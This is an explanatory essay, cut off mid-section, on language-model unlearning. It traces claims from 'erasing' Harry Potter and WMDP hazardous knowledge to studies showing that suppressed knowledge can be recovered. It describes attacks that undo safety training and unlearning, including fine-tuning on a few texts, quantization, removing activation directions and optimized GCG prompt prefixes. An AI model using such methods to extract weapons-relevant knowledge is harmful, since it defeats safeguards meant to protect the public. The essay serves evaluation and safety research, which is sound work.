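# How claims about language model unlearning moved from removal to attacker cost

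## What unlearning means and four ways to claim it worked

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to a legal concern. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. By the time someone asks, their data may already have helped shape a model, along with the data of thousands of other people. Machine-learning researchers often assume that Article 17 covers trained models, but this is still under discussion, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024).

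Large language models, which learn to predict the next word across enormous collections of text, brought further reasons for unlearning. One is copyright, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites the suit in which the New York Times accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training on its articles. Another is safety, since the training text includes material that could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Developers usually train a model to refuse requests for such help, but users can get around refusals with carefully built prompts known as jailbreaks. A model without the knowledge could not reveal it even when jailbroken, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes this stronger assurance as the appeal of unlearning. Much of the safety work measures progress on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used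 as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

### How a model holds what it has learned

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an input text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software gives the model a passage, compares the token it predicts with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real token more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. A sentence about the capital of France changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the next sentence, on another subject, changes many of the same weights again, so neither stage assigns a fact to a specific location in the weights.

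*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that one type of component, the multilayer perceptron, is the main store of facts. It also describes superposition, in which a model packs in more features than it has room to keep apart, so no weight corresponds to a single piece of knowledge. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites signs of strong superposition in four families of open models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that density, a model with 7 billion parameters would hold some 14 to 25 billion bits.

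A model can also store the same fact in more than one place. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked for the same facts in several formats, including open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice and statements to verify. They followed a 7-billion-parameter model through its training. In 47.9% of the testable cases, a fact that the model could already supply in one format did not appear on time in another format that the model could otherwise handle. They also searched for small groups of components tied to one fact in one format. In a representative test, switching off such a group cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on the other formats and facts changed by at most 8%. An unlearning method aimed at one format may therefore leave the fact available in others.

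Researchers usually can't check whether an edit changed the right weights, because they don't know which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by training the personal details of synthetic people into preselected weights. They then applied three leading unlearning methods and scored how well each method's changes singled out those weights, with 0.5 for indiscriminate change and 1.0 for perfect targeting. On email addresses in their 1-billion-parameter model, the best method scored 0.515, while a comparison method given the correct locations scored 0.915. Judged by the model's answers alone, the best method did nearly as well as the comparison method. The set-up is artificial, and Boglioni and colleagues allow that memory in ordinary models may not be very localized, which would make targeting harder still.

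This makes a model unlike a database, where an administrator can delete one row without changing the others. Bogen and colleagues stress that there is no clean way to identify and delete a specific piece of information in a model's parameters. The training dataset is a kind of database, so a developer can delete items from it and train a new model.

### Retraining and the standard it sets

The forget set is the material that a developer wants the model to lose. The retain set is the material the model should keep, which in the formal definitions means the rest of the training data. The retrained reference is a model trained from the start without the forget set. With an unlimited budget, developers could ship that model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that retraining is generally infeasible for large language models. Outside auditors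 also lack access to the proprietary data. Deletion requests keep arriving, and each batch would require retraining again.

Exact unlearning means producing the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) reports that the only known way to do this for models of this type is to retrain all or part of the model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme called SISA that reduces the amount of retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, so deleting an example requires retraining only the model for its shard. If the forget set is spread across every shard, the developer has to retrain all the models. SISA also doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

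Approximate unlearning edits the existing model instead. A typical method minimizes a sum of two terms: one penalizes the model for reproducing the forget set, and the other, multiplied by a constant that sets the balance, penalizes damage on the retain set. The simplest forgetting term is gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse. How close must the result come to the retrained reference? Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the requirement in a general form:

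Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model and Θ_R is the retrained reference. L is the probability distribution of models that a procedure yields, Dist is a chosen measure of the distance between two distributions, and τ is the tolerance. The formula compares distributions because training involves chance. Two retraining runs that differ only in their random seeds start with different weights, use the examples in a different order, and end with different weights.

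One popular choice of distance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

and that the same inequality hold with the two models exchanged. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and 40% of retrained models have some property. Then between about 36% and 44% of unlearned models must have it. Proofs of this kind exist for simpler models and for specially altered training, but *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) observes that the bulk of current work checks the definition by experiment.

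A model retrained without the forget set may still answer questions about it correctly by generalizing from the remaining data, so the target for unlearning is not necessarily a chance-level score. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes from which someone wants to delete two circles and a star. The retrained model still handles the deleted circles because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the deleted star because few others do. Removing the model's knowledge of circles altogether requires a different reference model, trained without any circles. Requests to remove hazardous knowledge are usually of this second kind, and the reference model is then hard even to specify, because that requires a list of every relevant text in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing knowledge altogether and call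 the deletion of particular examples "untraining", but the use of the term is disputed.

Thudi and colleagues showed that a developer can reach practically the same weights from different data by swapping batches of training examples for others that produce almost the same update. The weights alone therefore cannot prove that a given text went unused, and they conclude that only the procedure can be audited. Their argument applies most strongly to claims about a single finished model. A comparison of distributions is already, in a sense, a claim about procedures, but someone who has only the released model lacks the retrained reference needed to make it. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls such definitions inauditable from the released model for this reason.

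### Four claims

A report that unlearning worked may therefore mean quite different things. Four claims cover most of the ground:

1. Equivalence: the unlearned model matches the retrained reference within a stated tolerance.
2. Absence: the weights no longer contain the knowledge.
3. Non-expression: the model does not produce the knowledge in response to the prompts tested.
4. Bounded resistance: a named class of attack does not bring the knowledge back within a stated budget of access, data, training steps, tokens, compute and attempts.

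The claims are ordered roughly, but not strictly, by how much they imply about the state of the model, from most to least. Equivalence can hold without absence, since the retrained model in the shapes example still recognizes circles. A model scrambled into uselessness would show absence without equivalence. Bounded resistance comes last, even though showing it for a large budget takes much more evidence than showing non-expression. The knowledge may still be in the model, and the claim is only about how much effort it takes to extract.

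Absence, strictly defined, means that the unlearned weights carry no information about the correct answer. Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different had the other answer been true. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the correct answer Y is zero, or I(U(θ), Y) = 0. This definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

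Removal, in the practical sense, means that recovering the knowledge from the weights is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppression means that the knowledge stays in the weights but the model does not express it in ordinary use. In their survey, Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by which of the two their designers intended. They class gradient ascent as removal and training a model to reply "I don't know" as suppression. But they also discuss findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may work like suppression.

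Testers look for suppressed knowledge in several ways. They rephrase prompts, for instance in another language or question format. They train the model further, either on material chosen to bring the knowledge back (a relearning attack) or on harmless text not chosen for that purpose (benign fine-tuning). They quantize the model, rounding its weights to fewer bits, as people routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware. They also read or alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

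Quantization can undo unlearning without any new data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the rounding rule as Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where the step Δ is the largest absolute weight in a group divided by 2^(N−1), and N is the number of bits. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.8, the step is 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the edit is lost. Unlearning methods tend to make small edits to preserve the model's other abilities, so Zhang and colleagues expect rounding to undo many of them.

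### An invented example: from 64% to 26%

A hypothetical model correctly answers 64% of 400 four-choice questions on a restricted subject. After unlearning, it answers 26% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The standard error of a guesser's score is about 2 percentage points, so the new score is indistinguishable from guessing.

Of the claims listed, that result supports only non-expression, and only for these questions in this format. A model that always picked option A would score about the same, whatever knowledge its weights contained. Concluding more from such a score requires assuming that answers to a held-out question set are enough to show what knowledge remains. *K-Bench* (2026) identifies this assumption in methods that edit weights.

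To claim equivalence, the developer needs the retrained reference or a disclosed substitute, such as a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. Suppose models trained without the forget set score 38%, because general knowledge of the field is enough to rule out some wrong options. Then the unlearned model's 26% is too low to match the reference. A reference score of 26% would be encouraging, but it would be only one measurement. The developer should compare several unlearned models with several retrained ones on the probabilities they give to right and wrong answers, their performance on other subjects, and the results of membership inference tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training data.

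To test a claim of absence, a tester tries to recover the knowledge without teaching it again. Deeb and Roger randomly split the facts into two groups, where knowing one group doesn't help with the other. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the first group and question it on the second. If the invented model then scores 60% on the second group, the knowledge was still in the weights, provided that a model that never had those facts gains nothing from the same fine-tuning. A score that stays at 26% is evidence of absence but not proof, because a stronger attack might have succeeded. Given what Elhelo and colleagues found about question formats, the tester should also use formats other than multiple choice.

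To claim bounded resistance, the developer has to say who attacked the model and with what resources. The claim might be that no attacker with full access to the weights, 1,000 documents on the subject, 500 training steps and ten attempts got the score above 30%. The original 26% doesn't support this claim, because it was measured before any attack. The number of steps also needs a comparison. Deeb and Roger note that recovery after a given number of steps does not by itself show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed. The tester can run the same training on a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model returns to 60% after 2,000 steps and the other model needs 20,000 to get there, the unlearned model's weights still contained something that helped it relearn faster.

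## What papers and companies claimed in 2023 and early 2024

In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers announced that they had made a language model forget the Harry Potter books. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) worked on Llama2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had published. Pretraining it had taken Meta more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), so retraining it without the books was not practical. Eldan and Russinovich aimed instead to "approximately mimic the effect of retraining", which is a loose form of equivalence, one of the four claims set out above.

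### How the Harry Potter method worked

Eldan and Russinovich considered gradient ascent and rejected it. If Harry introduces himself with "Hello. My name is ____", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" would also damage its grasp of "my name is", because most of what a model needs to predict a novel is ordinary English. In a sentence that names Harry's two best friends, training would take many steps to make "Ron" unlikely, and the model would then predict "Hermione". They needed to replace each token with the one that a model never trained on the books would have predicted, which they called the generic prediction.

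To find it, they first trained the model further on the books. The resulting "reinforced" model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt points to Harry Potter. A token whose score rises during this extra training is probably specific to the books, so they subtracted the rise:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a model's list of scores, or logits, for every possible next token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and α is a constant, set to 5. In an invented example, "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced one, while "her" scores 6 and 5. The formula lowers "Ron" to 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 and leaves "her" at 6, so "her" becomes the generic prediction.

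The formula alone had two problems. Where the original model is already almost certain of a name, further training barely raises the name's score, so there is little to subtract. The reinforced model may also favor Hermione where the original favored Ron, and the formula then lowers the wrong name's score. Eldan and Russinovich therefore asked GPT-4 to list expressions specific to the books and suggest ordinary substitutes. The list grew to about 1,500 entries, including "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text and used the original model's next-token predictions on it in place of v_baseline in the formula.

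Finally, they fine-tuned the original model for roughly 150 steps on the real text of the books, with the generic predictions as the correct answers. In one passage, a sentence contains the names Hermione and Ron, and training pushes the model to continue with "Jack" where the book has "Harry". The reinforced model alone failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The substitutes alone could reduce familiarity with the books just as much, but did more damage to the model's other abilities.

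The training directly changes the model's response to a Harry Potter context. One sentence of the abstract describes the result that way, saying that fine-tuning erases the text from the model's memory "whenever it is prompted with its context". Taken literally, this means that the model does not produce the text when given that context, although "erases" and "memory" suggest something stronger. The better-known sentence omits the condition and says the method can "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". In a second version of the paper, Eldan and Russinovich left the abstract unchanged and added a link to the released model.

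### What Eldan and Russinovich tested and what they conceded

"Who's Harry Potter?" tested its model with 300 prompts, each built from a passage of the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 sorted the completions into four classes, ranging from details unique to the books to no familiarity. It proved inaccurate, so the researchers inspected the final model's completions by hand. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.040 after 20 steps of fine-tuning, and to 0.007 after 80. They also measured next-token probabilities on 30 prompts. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero in 120 steps, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Over the same 120 steps, none of seven general benchmarks dropped by more than 2.6 percentage points.

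The abstract gives the fine-tuning time as about one GPU-hour, but the introduction mentions roughly 30 minutes on four GPUs, which is about two GPU-hours. Either figure is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining.

None of these numbers compares the model with a version retrained without the books, and nobody had such a version of Llama2-7b. Eldan and Russinovich also ran the method on Phi-1.5, after adding the books to its training data themselves. The unmodified Phi-1.5 could have served as a rough reference, but they judged the results similar and reported figures only for Llama. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that the model didn't express knowledge of the books on their own prompts, with some exceptions. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and it still supplied the books' insult for wizards with non-magical parents.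 Eldan and Russinovich described these leaks as "wikipedia-level knowledge" and suspected that they came from training text outside the books.

They acknowledged that judging a model by its answers to prompts "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information", and that knowledge might still show in token probabilities, for example. They compared checking for unlearning to jailbreaking, and released the model so that others could attack it. They also doubted that the method would carry over to non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. They expected it to remove too much, such as what the model knew from encyclopedia articles about the series, and proposed fixing this by fine-tuning the model on related material, which they assumed would be easy.

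Eldan and Russinovich were less guarded in the companion post they published on Microsoft's website on 4 October 2023. They gave it the subtitle "Making LLMs forget" and headed one part "A New Dawn". They wrote that the model now made up answers about Harry Potter "in the absence of knowledge about the books", though their tests could not establish that the knowledge was absent. They also asked readers to "try to recover the erased knowledge", although knowledge that a reader could recover would not have been erased. But they put "forgets" in quotation marks in places and wrote that the method "may have limitations".

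Some journalists claimed more than the researchers had. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to Harry Potter to make AI forget about copyright material* described the method as erasing "all knowledge of the existence of the Harry Potter books". Eldan and Russinovich had not claimed that, and their list of leaks contradicts it. The headline of AI Business' *AI Models Can Now Selectively ‘Forget’ Data After Training* presented a result on one series of novels as a general ability of AI models, although the article quoted Eldan and Russinovich's line about limitations. Others soon responded to the request for outside tests. Within six months, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) disputed the claim of erasure. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM* shows the released model explaining the word "muggle" but crediting the books to Terry Pratchett.

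### WMDP and what its questions stand for

The next prominent claim concerned weapons rather than copyright, so a false claim of removal could do more harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), published in March, introduced a test for hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. It came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Scale AI, a company that supplies training data; and a group of academics and consultants.

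The questions themselves had to avoid revealing anything dangerous. The experts began with threat models, which set out the stages of an attack and the knowledge each stage requires. They then wrote questions about "precursors, neighbors, and emulations" of hazardous information, a phrase from *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. One question, which TIME printed, is about a feature of the Epstein-Barr virus that researchers use to study herpesviruses. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. Reviewers removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls. TIME put the payments to experts at $200,000.

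The launch set contained 4,157 questions. The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* that appeared at a machine-learning conference later in 2024 had 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

WMDP thus uses its questions as a proxy for knowledge of more dangerous facts, and that knowledge as a proxy for the ability to help with an attack. Li and colleagues had some evidence for the first proxy. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The second proxy is weaker. TIME pointed out that GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, although recent research had found it no more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than the internet.

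Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, argued to TIME that a low score on the test was more informative than a high one, and that a system with a low enough score was "very likely" safe. That inference is reasonable for a model that never learned the subject, but much weaker for a model trained to lower its score, since the training may only have suppressed the knowledge.

### From CUT to RMU

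Li and colleagues designed their method for a company that keeps the weights private and applies unlearning before serving the model to users, as the paper's deployment figure shows. Approved researchers could still have access to the original model under strict rules.

The March version of the method was called CUT. It works on activations at one layer of the model. Li and colleagues gave the model a prompt telling it that it was a novice in some subject, such as penetration testing, and another telling it that it was an expert. The difference between the two sets of activations gave them a direction, h, which they took to represent not knowing the subject. They then trained the model with a forget loss and a retain loss:

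L_forget = E ‖M_updated(x_f) − (M_frozen(x_f) + c · h)‖²

L_retain = E ‖M_updated(x_r) − M_frozen(x_r)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

M_frozen gives the activations of the original model and M_updated those of the model in training. E is the average over the texts. The forget loss is small when hazardous text, x_f, produces the original activations shifted by c steps in the novice direction. The retain loss is small when ordinary text, x_r, still produces the original activations. The constant α sets the balance between the two losses. The researchers used passages from Wikipedia as ordinary text. Their hazardous text consisted of biology papers and passages about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

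The researchers did not train on the WMDP questions because they wanted a method that would generalize from limited samples to a whole field. But the biology papers in the forget set included the ones experts had used to write the questions, so the test of generalization was easier than it sounds.

In the March text, Li and colleagues explained that the forget loss "bends the model representations towards those of a novice". This explanation did not last. A copy of the project's notes at Ecosyste.ms dates the revision to 23 April 2024. Further experiments had shown Li and colleagues that CUT worked by "increasing the norm of the activations, rather than steering towards a particular direction". In other words, the size of the push mattered, and its direction did not. They replaced the novice direction with a random one and renamed the method RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning.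 Its forget loss is, in simplified form,

L_forget = E ‖M_updated(x_f) − c · u‖²

where u is a random vector. The retain loss stayed the same.

The revision barely changed the scores, but it considerably changed how they could be interpreted. A model with a novice's representations would at least resemble a model that had never studied the subject, which is the idea behind equivalence. RMU instead drives the activations on hazardous text to very large values in an arbitrary direction. When Li and colleagues attacked the RMU version of Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, it produced strings of repeated words and punctuation, whereas a novice would more likely have given a fluent wrong answer.

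### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues reported these results for RMU on three open-weight models. A model that guessed at random would score 25 on WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade the model's conversation.

| Model | Stage | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | before | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
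| Zephyr-7B | after | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | before | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B | after | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | before | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | after | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

By this measure, RMU did much better than three earlier methods. The best of those lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 43.8%, and it cut the model's conversation grade from 7.33 to 1.43.

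The MMLU average dropped only slightly, but scores in some neighboring subjects fell sharply. Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology, which is about chance, and from 84% to 46% in computer security. College biology lost only about 5 points. Li and colleagues wrote that the method "unlearns too much". They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

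### Probes, prompts and fine-tuning

Li and colleagues noted that a model may hold more knowledge than its answers reveal. In one test of this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the model's activations, on half of the questions and tried them on the rest. The probes did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues concluded that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". This was the closest they came to claiming that the information was gone, but the test does not establish that. A linear probe detects only information that is easy to read from the activations, so the weights may still hold the information when the probe fails.

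Li and colleagues also attacked Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. They tried it on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search made the original model comply in fewer than 50 steps, but had not succeeded on the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. They called this "a signal towards the resilience" of the method. The result is already a small claim about resistance to a named attack for a stated number of steps, though it covers only two prompts.

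Researchers were also already writing about costs to an attacker. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues on the risk from malicious fine-tuning, subtitled *Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models*.

Li and colleagues applied the original version of the method to Mistral-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss leveled off, and its WMDP score recovered. They reported that the method was "unable to prevent finetuning from recovering performance" and that it did not reduce the risk from open-weight models. They did not report the same training on a model that had never been exposed to the material, so the experiment does not establish whether the knowledge was still in the model before fine-tuning.

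The paper's wording is stronger in its conclusion, which says the method "removes hazardous knowledge", than in its abstract, which says unlearning "may be a concrete path" to reducing misuse. The paper covers the result on open weights in a sentence of the discussion and a page of an appendix.

### "Mind wipe"

TIME covered the paper in March 2024 and called the method a "mind wipe" that the researchers had used to "excise" dangerous knowledge. It inferred from Yi-34B's scores of 31% in biology and 29% in cybersecurity that most of the hazardous knowledge was gone. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and an author of the paper, told the magazine that he hoped unlearning would become "ubiquitous practice" in future models. He also thought the method was likely to be robust, since his team had tested it in several ways.

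The metaphor was stronger than anything in the paper, but Li and colleagues had themselves inferred removal from low scores. The article was more cautious than its headline phrase suggests. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who later co-wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, told TIME that it is easy to test whether a model responds to questions, but that such a test might not show "whether information has truly been removed from an underlying model". TIME also said that unlearning would not work for models with published weights, because bad actors could teach them the material again. Hendrycks and Bogen agreed that developers should combine many safeguards.

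The Center for AI Safety's own publications differ in the same way. Its launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes CUT as a method "which removes hazardous knowledge, while retaining general model capabilities". In its newsletter for a general audience, the Center also describes unlearning as removal, defining it as taking information out of a model's weights. But it also says there that fine-tuning can recover the knowledge, states twice that CUT does not mitigate the risks from open-source models, and advises developers to consider this before releasing new ones. For closed models that customers fine-tune, it proposes that the provider apply unlearning again afterwards to remove any hazardous knowledge that has come back.

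## Experiments that recovered supposedly removed knowledge

Li and colleagues' fine-tuning on the forget set did not show whether the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the forget set could have taught it to the model again. In 2024, researchers recovered knowledge without supplying it by asking new kinds of questions, altering the model's activations, training it on unrelated text or other facts, and rounding its weights.

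Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter and released for others to attack. The unlearning held up well on Eldan and Russinovich's own familiarity score, but the model answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original Llama did. Lynch and colleagues also probed the model's internal representations. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the probes extracted the knowledge at comparable rates from the original and the unlearned model.

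This result is stronger evidence than the failure of Li and colleagues' probes on CUT, because a successful probe has found information in the activations.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Princeton, asked whether unlearning differs from ordinary refusal training once an attacker seriously tries to undo it. For safety purposes, they argued, unlearning has failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training them on data with little or no information about the target. Knowledge recovered in either way has to come from the model itself.

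They compared three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published. They trained the second with negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that treats hazardous answers as examples of what not to produce, and added a term to preserve other knowledge. They trained the third to refuse, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer. GPT-4 wrote the training questions for the second and third models from the texts that accompany WMDP.

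A model that refuses to answer a question may still retain the knowledge needed to answer it. Łucki and colleagues therefore ignored the text the models generated and took the letter, A to D, with the highest probability as each model's answer. On the biology questions, the unprotected model scored 64.4%. The table gives the protected models' scores in percent.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
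|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Switching off selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

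The fine-tuning on retain-set texts is the clearest case of benign fine-tuning, because those texts cover general biology and do not overlap with the forget set. Ten of them could hardly teach a model the answers to 1,273 specialized questions, but fine-tuning on ten restored about 92% of the accuracy lost to RMU, 80% of that lost to refusal training and 66% of that lost to NPO. The models' MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points. With 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered fully.

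Łucki and colleagues also ran a test that left the weights unchanged. For each layer, they calculated the average difference between the activations of the original model and those of the protected one, then removed the direction of that difference from the protected model's activations as it ran. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original's. Arditi and Chughtai had already found, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), that removing a single direction recovers much of the hazardous knowledge. In Łucki and colleagues' comparison, that simpler version reached 54.2%.

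The prefix attack was a version of GCG, the automated prompt search that had failed against Li and colleagues' unlearned model. Łucki and colleagues modified the search to suit unlearned models and ran it on six questions. The prefixes they found raised the RMU model's score on the whole biology test by 24 points. Li and colleagues' result therefore applied to one version of the attack, and a fairly small change reversed it.

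RMU looked best on the test that reads answers from the middle layers, which recovered far more from the refusal-trained model. On every other test in the table, RMU was the easiest of the three methods to undo. This confirms the doubt about failed probes, because the answers were unreadable in the RMU model's activations even though its weights still held what was needed to produce them.

Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning methods "primarily obscure knowledge rather than eliminate it". They also wrote in a heading that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". The table supports the first statement better than the second, because NPO scored lower than refusal training under every attack listed. NPO therefore resisted somewhat better, although it also failed when attackers used more data.

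Łucki and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full access to the weights and to the original model or an equivalent, which is more access than Li and colleagues had designed RMU to withstand. An attacker who can only send prompts could not fine-tune the model or alter its activations. They could use a prefix that someone else had found, but finding one required access to the weights.

### Recovering a fact without teaching it

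A serious attacker would train on whatever he could find about the subject, not just on unrelated text. A tester who did the same would not know whether the model had remembered the facts or learned them from the new text. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger, in a paper published in October 2024, split the facts that a model was supposed to have lost into two groups. The attacker trains on one group and has to recover the other. According to their abstract, they wanted to determine whether unlearning was "removing information from the model weights or just making it harder to access".

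Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the founding years of 100 organizations. The tester fine-tunes the model on 80 of them and then asks about the other 20, offering four neighboring years for each. A model that never knew any of these dates would learn from the 80 to answer with a year, and perhaps that most of the organizations date from the twentieth century. But the training would not help it choose among the four years for the other 20, so it would score about 25% on them. If the unlearned model scores 70%, the dates must have come from its weights, since nothing else in the experiment contained them.

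Real facts are harder to separate from one another than founding years are. Two exam questions about the same virus may share an answer or rule out each other's wrong options, so training a model on one would help it answer the other. The tester would mistake this improvement for memory unless they gave the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts and compared the results.

Deeb and Roger's attack restored accuracy to 88% of its level before unlearning, a figure that 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press article, also cites. The 88% is a share of the original score, not of the accuracy lost. If a model had scored 70% before unlearning and 30% after it, restoring 88% of the original score would bring it to about 62%, recovering roughly four-fifths of the lost accuracy.

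The 88% applies to facts that models had learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger cautioned that unlearning may look more robust than it is when the model learned the facts later, through fine-tuning. Many tests use facts learned this way, such as the biography of an invented person, because researchers then know exactly what the model was taught.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the forgotten material came back when they quantized unlearned models. Models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities retained on average 21% of that material at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding discards information, so the recovered material must already have been in the weights. A user who quantizes an unlearned model could therefore reverse the unlearning by accident.

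### Two studies in November 2026

In late 2026, companies were still publishing new evidence that unlearning might only hide knowledge, an idea by then two years old. On 30 November, Microsoft Research released a controlled study by Ayush Gupta, Hima Varshini Surisetty and colleagues. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests gave different results when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The summary describes a gap between appearing to forget information and "making it resistant to recovery". It treats resistance as the goal, whereas the Microsoft researchers who announced the Harry Potter result in 2023 had written of erasing.

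eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) adds that researchers from Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". The words "up to" make this the highest of several results, not a typical one. Its meaning also depends on the unit. Recovering 84.3% of facts with one prompt each would be a much stronger result than recovering 84.3% of facts when a fact counts as soon as any of many prompts succeeds. The number therefore can't be set beside Deeb and Roger's 88%, which compares a model's accuracy after an attack with its accuracy before unlearning.

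A week earlier, on 23 November, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap had published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a study from a fellowship program at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They examined unlearned models that other researchers had made public, 23 in total according to the Argentine news site Infobae. All had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and they were tested on the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

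Accuracy had fallen toward chance on the usual multiple-choice test, in which a model picks a letter. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. Hypothetically, a model might rate A, B, C and D as equally likely, so that its choice of letter is a guess. Given only the question, the same model might still assign the text of the correct answer twice the probability of any other option's text.

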